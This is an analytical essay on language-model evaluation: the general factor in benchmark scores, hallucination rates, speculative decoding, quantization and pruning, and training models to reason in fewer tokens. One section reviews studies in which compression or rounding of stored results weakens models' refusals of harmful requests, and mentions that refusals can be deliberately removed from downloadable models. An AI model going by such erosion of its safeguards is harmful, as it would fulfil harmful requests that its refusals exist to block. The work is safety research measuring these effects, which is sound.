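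The final figure of 64% is very weak evidence, as Krakauer acknowledges, because it rests on only four models. With random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would account for around 60% of the variance on average. A comparison that adds a test of graduate-level science is better supported, because it uses seven models in each of the second and third periods. On those five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third.

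Krakauer attributes this fall to real differences in how companies had begun to build and train their models. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a test, their scores move closer together and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, so correlations can fall even if no model has become more specialized. With only seven models in each period, one or two unusual ones could also have changed the result considerably.

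When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component explained 90% of the variance on the five tests. Part of that is because newer models do better on all five tests. After Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time on each test, the share fell to 77%, so there is a strong general factor even among models of similar age.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. In the remainder, seven of the ten pairs of tests were negatively correlated, and the average correlation over all ten pairs was −0.24. Krakauer concluded that gains in one kind of skill come partly at the expense of another. If so, improving a model at one task would tend to make it worse at others.

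But the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. In the invented table, subtracting each model's average leaves Model A with +10 in mathematics and −10 in coding, although there is no evidence in the table that learning one harms the other. With five tests of about equal weight, the remainders must have an average correlation of roughly −0.25, which is almost exactly what Krakauer found. The differences between pairs are more informative. The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at +0.59, and those for grade-school mathematics and programming at +0.53, so models seem to differ in which of these two groups of skills they are better at.

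### The deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only improve the model at everything at once. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all of the abilities.

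In the deep world, a company that wants a better tax model can't get it from 80 correct answers to 95 without also improving it at chemistry, Portuguese and breaking into computers. In the contingent world, the company can improve the model at tax alone, as long as it doesn't pay for the other improvements.

A third possibility comes from the older debate about human intelligence. Krakauer notes that psychologists since Godfrey Thomson in 1916 have shown that a general factor can arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of abilities, even if no single ability influences them all. On this view, gains from training on one task would spread, but mainly to similar tasks.

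Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation. The second component is one reason, because Claude models became very good at agentic work without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Another is that developers are spending heavily on specialized training material, including reinforcement learning exercises for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this if any training improved everything. Epoch AI acknowledges that neither point is decisive, because specialized training could still have large benefits elsewhere.

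History has examples of both. Before language models became large, researchers built separate systems for translation, summarization and other language tasks. Then networks trained only to predict the next word on fairly unselected web pages outperformed many of these systems. That result looks much more like the deep world. Early training on a huge variety of text may produce broad ability, while later training on particular tasks may add narrower skills. Benchmark scores for finished models can't test this, because they reflect both stages.

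Epoch AI suggests looking for a new benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. If scores on it still followed the general component, that would support the deep explanation. But people outside the companies don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model.

Progress could stay broad even if the contingent explanation is right. Developers can keep adding tasks to training as long as they have the money, data and computing power, and Epoch AI expects abilities to keep improving quite generally under those conditions. But that breadth would result from spending decisions, which a company or government could change.

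### Why comparing models cannot settle it

Correlations between models show how different models compare, but not what happens to one model when its developer changes it. Similarly, taller people tend to be heavier, but an adult who gains weight doesn't grow taller.

The invented table shows that the general factor can fail to distinguish a narrow gain from a general one. Suppose the developer of Model B trains it on mathematics until its mathematics score rises from 30 to 70, while its coding and law scores stay the same. The first component would still account for 88% of the variance. It would also account for 88% if the training instead raised all three of Model B's scores by 20 points.

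The models in real tables also differ in many ways, and any difference that affects scores on all the tests will help to create a general factor. Size is an obvious candidate. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied a large collection of openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's number of weights.

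In a standard factor analysis of the same data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns then fitted a version in which model size influences the abilities and scores level off near the top and bottom of each test. This version had two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor in earlier studies largely reflected model size.

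That may be too strong. Size accounted for less than half of the variation in the dominant factor, and a correlation of 0.48 between tasks is still substantial. Some of that correlation may come from other traits that good models share, such as more or better training data. But a developer who improves a finished model at one task usually doesn't change its size or repeat its first stage of training, so we can learn little about the likely side effects from correlations with these causes.

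Only an experiment can reveal those, for example one that trains a model on mathematics and then tests it on other subjects.

### Specialist systems

Specialist systems can be highly accurate without being general, which contradicts the strongest version of the deep explanation. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played better than any human but could do nothing else. AlphaFold, from the same company, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. For many proteins its predictions are close to laboratory measurements, but it can't answer a question about tax or write a computer program.

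Specialized systems such as AlphaGo hardly appear in the benchmark record. Epoch AI's main index combines many benchmarks into one score and requires results on at least four of them, but AlphaGo could not take any language test. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialized models may score low on the index even if they are very capable in their own field. The data therefore come almost entirely from models that their developers wanted to be good at many things, which makes a general factor more likely to appear, whatever its cause.

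AlphaGo and AlphaFold show that accuracy without generality is possible, but their developers built each system for one purpose from the beginning rather than improving one skill in a general model. Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and AlphaFold could learn from a large collection of known protein structures. Many commercial tasks are different. A tax assistant, for example, has to understand a customer's description of an unusual business, which may require much of the broad knowledge that a specialist system leaves out.

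A narrow system, such as a program that only finds flaws in software, would score very low on generality but could still be dangerous.

General models are also starting to do specialist work. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task researchers usually give to specialized biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to all five chosen targets. About 11% of the designs showed signs of attaching, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

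This fits the deep explanation, since a general-purpose model was useful in a field that had seemed to need its own systems. But specialized models helped supply the protein sequences and choose among the candidates, so the result came from both general and specialized systems. The result also can't show whether the skill was a side effect of general training or came from biology material that OpenAI had deliberately included.

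A developer can therefore build an accurate system that isn't general, but improving a general system may also give it specialist skills. If a policy aims to limit generality, starting with a narrow system may be safer than trying to improve a general one at a single task.

### Admitting ignorance

One part of accuracy does seem to vary somewhat independently of general ability, namely how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said it didn't know. A benchmark that counts only correct answers rewards guessing, because a guess is sometimes right. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that also measures whether models recognize gaps in their knowledge.

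Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer rather than declining or giving a partial one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The company's October 2026 article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gives a rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

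Suppose two models with these rates each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and never give partial answers. At 59%, a model answers 236 of the other 400 questions wrongly, so 28% of its answers are wrong. At 11%, it answers only 44 wrongly, so 7% of its answers are wrong. A user can therefore rely much more on the second model's answers, even though both models get the same number of questions right.

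The two real models are close in overall ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. The index depends slightly on guessing, because the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The difference of 48 percentage points in that rate is therefore worth about 2.4 points to Gemini 4 Carbon, and GPT-6.2 Astra's lead would be somewhat larger if the index left the rate out.

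Results for other models also suggest that the two qualities are partly separate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. That rate is similar to GPT-6.2 Astra's, while the small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%. In September 2026, on an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in another small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

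A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgment. A useful model has to decline the questions it would have got wrong and answer the others, which is a skill in itself.

Google reduced guessing in its Gemini models without losing much accuracy. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Figures from Artificial Analysis show that the share of questions answered correctly went from 56% to 55%. Because the hallucination rate covers only questions the model didn't answer correctly, this works out to about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Google may have changed many other things between the two releases, so the comparison doesn't show that it could have reduced guessing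 without changing anything else.

The effort setting may also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. If both settings use the same weights, the difference comes from how the model uses the knowledge stored in them, so guessing is partly a propensity and not only a matter of capability.

This gives the company with the tax model a limited way to improve reliability. If the model, which gets 20 of every 100 questions wrong, learned to pass ten of those 20 to a human accountant and answered the rest, 80 of its 90 answers would be right, or 89%. It would have learned nothing new about tax law, and the accountant would still have to answer the ten questions it passed on.

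## Experiments that run or compress a finished model

The simplest way to learn what happens when a developer changes a model is to take a finished model, make it faster or smaller, and test it again. Comparing different models can't show this. Some speed-ups provably don't change the model's output. Others alter the weights, and researchers have to find out what else changes.

### Speed-ups that leave the output alone

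A large model writes slowly mainly because the computer has to read almost all of its weights from memory for every token. Checking several tokens together can take little longer than writing one, because the computer still reads the weights only once. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Chordiya (2026), in *Lossless but Not Free*, gives the steps:

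1. The draft model writes a few tokens. For each position, the program keeps the probability *q* that the draft model gave to every possible token.
2. The large model computes its own probabilities *p* for the same positions.
3. The program goes through the guesses in order and accepts each one with probability min(1, *p*/*q*).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from the leftover probability. This is *p* − *q* for tokens where *p* is larger and zero for the others, scaled up so that it adds up to 1. If the program accepts every guess, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities.

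Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The large model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the draft model gives them 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability, *p* | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Draft model's probability, *q* | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of accepting the guess | 0.75 | 1 |
| Guessed and accepted | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Drawn after a rejection | 0 | 0.2 |
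| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The draft model guesses A too often, so the program rejects a quarter of its A guesses, or 20% of all guesses. Only B has a higher probability in the large model than in the draft model, so B replaces every rejected A. A and B then appear with exactly the large model's probabilities.

The same argument works for any number of tokens. The program guesses and accepts a token with probability min(*p*, *q*), and draws it as a replacement with probability max(0, *p* − *q*). *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) proved that these two probabilities always add up to *p*. A bad draft model therefore slows the process but doesn't change each token's probability. In the example, the program accepts 80% of guesses. If that rate held at every position, guessing four tokens at a time would produce about 3.4 tokens per pass of the large model.

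Chordiya tested this on a laptop with a draft model of 0.5 billion weights and a larger model of 1.5 billion. Token frequencies did not detectably differ between the two methods in samples of about 9,200 tokens each. When the program always took the most likely token instead of drawing at random, both methods produced identical text for all five test prompts. Token counts don't measure the quality of reasoning, so the proof is stronger evidence than the test. The speed gain was less dependable. The best of five combinations of models and software ran 1.61 times as fast as normal, but three ran slower than normal.

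Real programs can also depart from the proof. Chordiya found that one program for quantized models gave slightly different results when it processed five tokens together instead of one at a time, which could change the top choice when two tokens were almost tied. Some programs skip the leftover calculation and draw the replacement from the large model's ordinary probabilities. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this shortcut as widely used. In the example above, the shortcut would produce A 72% of the time instead of 60%.

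Companies already sell speed separately from ability. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Fast mode* describes an option that produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from some Claude models. Anthropic says this is the same model in "a faster inference configuration", with no change in intelligence or capabilities. Customers have only that description to rely on, but they could check it by asking the same questions many times at both speeds and comparing the scores. Lowering the effort setting also gives quicker answers, but the model then uses fewer tokens and may answer less thoroughly.

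Fast mode costs more per token than the standard speed. For Claude Opus 5.5, the price is $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A customer with a fixed budget therefore gets fewer attempts, while a customer with a deadline gets more. If the company's description is right, each attempt is just as likely to succeed. Fast mode is the clearest case of a model becoming faster without becoming more general.

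### How quantization and pruning change a model

Quantization rounds the weights. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7. With 4 bits per weight, the computer can store only 16 values, such as −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7. It rounds weights of 0.23, −0.47, 0.68 and 0.04 to 0.2, −0.5, 0.7 and 0. If every input is 1, the weighted sum changes from 0.48 to 0.4. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and no weight in this range is off by more than about 0.003. With 3 bits there are only eight values, and errors can reach about 0.1.

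In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold in a family of small open models. Simple rounding did little harm at 4 bits or more but a lot at 3 bits. Other methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model and choose rounded values that change its calculations as little as possible.

Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. The simplest method removes the smallest weights. Another, called Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input is usually about 0.1, while another weight is 0.1 and its input is usually about 2. Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first, because the other contributes four times as much to the result.

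Neither method always makes a model faster. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested both on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Quantizing the model to 4 bits shrank it from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes, small enough for many laptops, but did not increase the total number of tokens it handled per second. Pruning the least useful half of the weights, wherever they were, saved no memory and raised the speed by only 2%. Removing two of every four neighboring weights, a pattern that some chips can exploit, raised the speed by 72% but damaged the model more.

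At very low precision, a model may also use more tokens. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) found that 2-bit versions of Qwen3 reasoning models often repeated themselves or failed to finish their reasoning traces. The traces could become so long that the models saved no time overall, even though each token took less time to generate.

### Which abilities fade first

Some earlier studies found that compressed models lost facts before other abilities, while others found that facts survived and reasoning got worse. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model's score falls from 65% to 45% on both a written-answer test and a multiple-choice test with four options per question. On the written test, the model has lost about 31% of its original score. On the multiple-choice test, guessing alone would give 25%, so the model's score above chance has halved,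 from 40 points to 20.

*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) recalculated 13 published rankings after correcting for chance or comparing tests with the same answer format. In nine of them, the reported difference shrank, vanished or reversed.

Wang and Bacgi also ran their own experiment with eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights and 16 tasks with short answers. They damaged the models at random in four ways, such as adding noise to the weights or removing layers, and compressed them with two pruning methods and GPTQ. The tasks failed in nearly the same order each time. Within a model, the typical correlation between the effects of two kinds of random damage was 0.90, and between compression and random damage it was 0.875. The abilities that failed first were mostly those where the undamaged model had only slightly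 favored the right answer. The models also lost facts with rare answers before facts with common ones.

A compressed model can therefore keep a good average score while losing unusual knowledge. That could matter in medicine, where the right diagnosis may be a rare one. Compression might also remove some obscure dangerous knowledge, but Wang and Bagci didn't test this, and a developer couldn't rely on it.

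The order was less consistent for longer answers. On four tasks including code and multi-step reasoning, only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order, and multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. Cheng and colleagues also found no fixed order when they compared mathematics, code and multi-step questions in twelve models. So compression seems to affect short answers predictably, but not longer ones.

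Von Rad and colleagues found that the losses can be much worse on reasoning. The table below gives the share of each original score that two models kept after compression. The safety score combines how well a model resists harmful requests with how well it avoids refusing harmless ones.

| Model | Compression | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8% | 87% | 98% |
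| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda, half of weights removed | 84% | 40% | 101% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | AWQ, 4 bits | 99% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPTQ, 4 bits | 99% | 99% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda, half of weights removed | 90% | 79% | 77% |

Reasoning may suffer more because small losses of accuracy at each step add up over a long answer. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) gives a similar explanation for results with a different kind of pruning. Some models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. When researchers limited Qwen3-30B-A3B to two experts per token, it kept 60% of its score on knowledge questions but less than 14% on mathematics and code. With six experts, it had kept slightly more of its score on mathematics and code than on knowledge, so testing only mild pruning would have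 been misleading about which abilities heavier pruning harms most.

The sample text that a pruning method uses also affects which abilities survive, so developers can partly choose which to protect. The sample is usually ordinary web text. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science problems instead, a pruned Llama-3.1-8B answered 55% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems correctly, up from 37%, and its knowledge scores held up.

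Damage can also vary widely between languages. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), removing half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda lowered its score on written answers by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, so testing only in English would have missed nearly all of the loss.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, which analyzed more than 1,500 quantized models, found that quantization degraded small models trained on a lot of text more than it degraded larger or less trained ones. Results from older models may therefore understate how much quantization degrades newer models of the same size.

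These experiments give little reason to think that compression makes a model more general. Some scores rise slightly, but most stay about the same or fall. The losses are often small at 4 bits, so a model compressed that far probably keeps most of its dangerous abilities, and more people can afford to run it.

### Whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests

A developer who checks only that a compressed model still works well may miss a change in its propensities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Q-resafe* that all four quantization methods they tested made models less safe. One of the methods also retrains the model while reducing its precision. After this method quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits and retrained it on ten harmless conversations, the model complied with 16.9% of harmful requests, up from 0.3%. At 8 bits, where rounding errors are far smaller, it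 still complied with 15.1%, so the retraining may have done more harm than the rounding.

More recent studies have tested quantization without retraining. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six open models, none much larger than 7 billion weights. It measured quality mainly by how closely the answers matched reference answers, and safety partly by how often the models refused harmful requests. In nine versions, quality stayed within two percentage points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

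Seven of those nine versions used AWQ or GPTQ, though only 11 of all 51 versions used either method. According to an AI judge, the refusal rate changed by no more than three points in each of the six 4-bit versions that used Q4_K_M, another common format. So the number of bits alone doesn't determine how much refusals change. A second AI judge relabeled a large sample of the results and confirmed all nine cases. But similarity to a reference answer is a rough measure of quality, and a harder test might have shown that some of these models had lost abilities.

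Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how much performance a model retained and how much safety it retained. With so few combinations, the true correlation could still be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45, so a moderate link is possible. Pruning half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights destroyed most of its reasoning but left its safety score intact. Under the same method, Qwen-2.5-7B lost much less of its reasoning but nearly a quarter of its safety score. Truthfulness did tend to fall along with performance.

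A developer can even change how often a model refuses requests without changing its weights. While a model writes, the computer stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded these stored results in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, though a standard measure of how well it predicts text got only 3% worse. The precision at which refusals began to collapse varied so much between model families that no single setting was safe for all of them.

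### Whether quantization differs from random damage

Quantization might weaken refusals only because any change of that size to the weights would. Kaya (2026) tested this in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* by comparing quantized models with copies that had different errors of the same size. The tests used three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights and two sets of harmful requests, and an AI judge labelled the replies.

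Quantization to 4 bits raised Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful replies from 18.0% to 24.2% on one set of requests. On the other set, it lowered the share of requests that Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled from 45.0% to 34.8%. The Llama model also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change on either set.

The AI judge may have underestimated the change in Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya labeled some of the replies by hand without knowing which version had written them, and estimated a rise of 19 percentage points, with a plausible range of 6 to 33. Both methods showed a rise.

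Kaya then shuffled the actual rounding errors among nearby weights or replaced them with random noise of the same size. Averaged over six of these copies per model, the rate of harmful replies rose by only 0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by only 1.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B. Reversing the sign of every rounding error also reversed the estimated change in behavior, though neither reversed result was statistically significant by itself. Doubling the errors made the changes larger, and halving them made the changes smaller.

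Kaya concluded that the changes depended on the particular rounding errors, not just their size. The evidence is weaker for Llama-3.2-3B, because its three shuffled copies produced about half of the real change on average. Individual random copies also moved by as much as seven points in either direction. Whether refusals rise, fall or stay the same in a 4-bit version may therefore be partly a matter of chance, which would help explain why earlier studies disagreed.

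General losses from quantization seem to depend less on the method. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues found that different 3-bit and 4-bit methods tended to make large errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. A developer may therefore be able to use one quantized version to predict which texts will cause large errors in another, but should test refusals separately in each.

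The usual quality checks can miss the problem. With errors half the normal size, Llama-3.2-3B predicted harmless text almost as well as before, but it already fulfilled 5.8 percentage points fewer harmful requests. Testing a few requests by hand wouldn't be reliable either, so developers need to compare rates over hundreds of requests. Even 8-bit versions, whose overall rate didn't change significantly, got a different label from the judge on 3% to 10% of requests in one test.

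They can also repair some of the damage. Chen and colleagues restored refusals by adjusting only the weights that mattered most for safety. *Q-realign* (2026) uses quantization itself to restore refusals that a model lost through later training. This took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights.

Compression can therefore change a model's propensities without adding to its abilities. A company that has tested the original model can't assume that a compressed copy with the same benchmark scores is equally safe. Such a copy may not count as "similarly safe" under the European Union's code of practice. Accidental changes matter less for models that anyone can download, because people who don't want refusals can remove them deliberately. Such changes matter more when a company offers a compressed copy to customers who expect it to behave like the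 original.

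## Experiments that train a model to reason in fewer steps

Quantization and pruning aim to reduce the computation needed for each token. A developer can also train a model to write fewer tokens. The company with the tax model might do this to cut its answers from 2,000 tokens to 400. Reasoning models usually write many tokens they don't need, because ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a right answer whatever its length, with no penalty for checking the same result repeatedly.

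### How a length penalty changes the reward

The usual method is to give long answers a smaller reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives a common formula. The reward for a correct answer is 1 − γ × length, where length is measured in tokens and γ (gamma) is a small number that the developer chooses. The reward for a wrong answer is 0. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards for that question more likely and the others less likely.

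Suppose γ subtracts 0.05 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens. On an easy tax question, a correct answer of 400 tokens gets a reward of 0.98, and a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets 0.90. With training, the model becomes more likely to give the short answer, which doesn't reduce its accuracy because both answers are correct.

On a hard question, the model might be right 20% of the time when it reasons for 2,000 tokens and 40% of the time when it reasons for 12,000. A correct short answer gets a reward of 0.9 and a correct long answer gets 0.4, so the average reward is 0.18 for short attempts and 0.16 for long ones. Training then favors the short attempts, even though they are right half as often.

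The penalty can make the model less likely to produce a correct answer. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times. Four attempts are wrong, three are right after 2,000 tokens, and one is right after 14,000. The average reward is 0.375, but the long correct answer earns 0.3, so training makes it less likely. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) noticed this problem in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* and changed the calculation so that a correct answer never counts as below average.

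Peng and colleagues tested a plain length penalty by training a 1.5-billion-weight model on competition mathematics. Accuracy on the hardest contest problems fell from 31.1% to 27.5%. On grade-school problems, the average answer shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224 and accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%, so a penalty can reduce accuracy on easy questions too. Their own method compares the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers, and weakens the penalty on hard problems. It cut the average grade-school answer to 672 tokens and left accuracy at 86.9%. The model could therefore solve these problems as accurately with 60% fewer tokens, but probably not with 87% fewer.

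### Penalties that relax on hard problems

*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a larger model, with 15 billion weights. It multiplied the penalty on each correct answer by the share of correct attempts at that problem. In the hard example above, if half the attempts are short and half are long, 30% of them are correct, so the penalty shrinks to 30% of its normal size. Short attempts then earn 0.19 on average and long ones 0.33, so training favors the long ones.

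The researchers trained the model on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, following instructions and using software functions. They compared the relaxed penalty with an otherwise identical fixed one. Both penalties applied only to answers that came close to the length limit. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Test | Before this training | Fixed penalty | Relaxed penalty |
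|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 73.3% (16,600) | 71.7% (11,100) | 78.3% (11,300) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 68.8% (10,500) | 68.9% (4,500) | 69.8% (5,800) |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 76.4% (3,500) | 75.6% (1,500) | 77.3% (1,900) |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 61.4% (14,900) | 67.7% (7,000) | 70.8% (7,400) |

On the hardest contest problems, the model with the relaxed penalty wrote more than the one with the fixed penalty and got 22% right instead of 10%. It used about as many reasoning steps as the original model, but about 35% fewer tokens per step when its answer was correct. Most of the reduction in tokens therefore seems to have come from terser wording rather than skipped steps.

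The gains in accuracy may have little to do with brevity. The original model had no reinforcement learning, which often raises accuracy by itself, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained the same way without a length penalty. Tan and colleagues did compare their method for shortening answers with ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 7 billion weights scored 49.6% on the 2024 AIME contest before training, 52.7% after training with their method, and 55.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On this contest, shortening answers seems to improve accuracy only when the comparison is with the original model. On two easier sets of problems, the model trained to shorten its answers did slightly better than the one with ordinary training.

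Shortening a model's reasoning doesn't always make it less accurate on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several length penalties on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Across six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the model averaged 45.7% after training without a penalty and 46.5% with an adaptive penalty, which cut the length of its reasoning by a third. A static penalty cut the length by more than half but lowered accuracy to 42.7%.

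### Shorter answers from a simple limit

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA got some of the largest savings with the crudest penalty. In *DLER*, they gave no reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens, even if it was right. Earlier attempts to do this had lowered accuracy, which the researchers blamed on the training method rather than the penalty.

At the start of training, the model learned nothing from nearly half of the questions because all 16 attempts at each one earned no reward, mostly for running over the limit. DLER replaces these questions, and those on which every attempt succeeds, with questions where only some attempts succeed. It also measures how much rewards vary across a whole batch of questions instead of for each question separately, which makes training less erratic.

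DLER's third change is to loosen a safeguard that stops a single update from changing a token's probability too much. The researchers found that this safeguard often blocked learning on words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which models tend to use to begin a new line of reasoning. Loosening it lets the model still learn when to use these words.

With these changes, a 7-billion-weight model's average answer shrank by 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Its accuracy rose on all five sets of mathematics problems, by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points. A 1.5-billion-weight model's answers became 77% shorter, and its accuracy also rose on all five. Some of these gains may again come from the extra training itself.

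A stronger model with 8 billion weights did less well. Its answers became about 55% shorter, but its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues suspected that the public training problems were too easy for it. They recovered the loss by keeping only the largest quarter of the changes that training had made to the weights, reducing those by 30% and adding them to the original model. The resulting model scored 66.7% and still wrote 46% fewer tokens than the original.

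### Spending the saved time on more answers

The original 7-billion-weight model took an average of 93 seconds to answer one AIME problem on a single chip, and about 55% of its answers were right. In 85 seconds, the shortened model could write 256 answers to the same problem in parallel, and at least one was right for 83% of the problems. Liu and colleagues describe this as 28% higher accuracy, but the difference is 28 percentage points. Shorter reasoning saved time, which could then be used to get a right answer to more problems without further training.

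This gain depends on being able to recognize the right answer among the 256, as with other kinds of repeated attempts. The original model took longer, 221 seconds, but reached the same 83% with only 16 answers. Judging by the average lengths, those 16 answers contained about 210,000 tokens, while the shortened model's 256 contained about 830,000, so a user paying by the token would have spent less with the original.

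The smaller model saved time and tokens. The shortened version needed 128 answers, or about 450,000 tokens, to solve 80% of the problems, while the original needed 64 answers, or about 1.1 million tokens. The contest has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer can change these figures considerably.

### Training on short solutions that the model could not have found

DLER lets a model find its own short solutions. Copying short solutions written with help can have a very different effect. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* with what appears to be the same 7-billion-weight model. In self-distillation, one copy of a model, the teacher, sees extra information, such as a worked solution. Another copy, the student, learns to imitate the teacher without seeing that information.

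The researchers first tested the model on 100 problems that were hard for it, with and without a full solution to follow. Without the solution, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem and got 30% right. With it, the model wrote about 1,900 tokens per problem and got 98% right.

The researchers then made two sets of 800 correct answers. The model wrote one set without help, using about 12,000 tokens per answer, and the other while it could see a solution, using about 2,000. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and tested both copies on new problems.

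| Test | Original model | Trained on long answers | Trained on short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

Training on short answers lowered the model's score by between a quarter and two thirds, while training on long ones changed it little. Every answer in both sets was correct, so checking the training data for errors would not have warned a developer of the drop.

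The researchers also tried a gentler method, on-policy self-distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher, which is given the solution, produces probabilities for each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The 7-billion-weight model's answers became shorter, but its score fell by about 40% on the 2024 AIME and 15% on the easier AMC problems. It had not trained on either set. With ordinary reinforcement learning, both scores rose slightly.

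### The loss of expressed doubt

Kim and colleagues think the short solutions taught the model to stop expressing doubt. They counted uses of ten words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check", and found about 180 per answer when the model worked alone but only nine when it was given a solution. A teacher model that has the solution has little need to look for errors. A student model that copies this confident style doesn't have the solution, so it is less likely to detect its mistakes.

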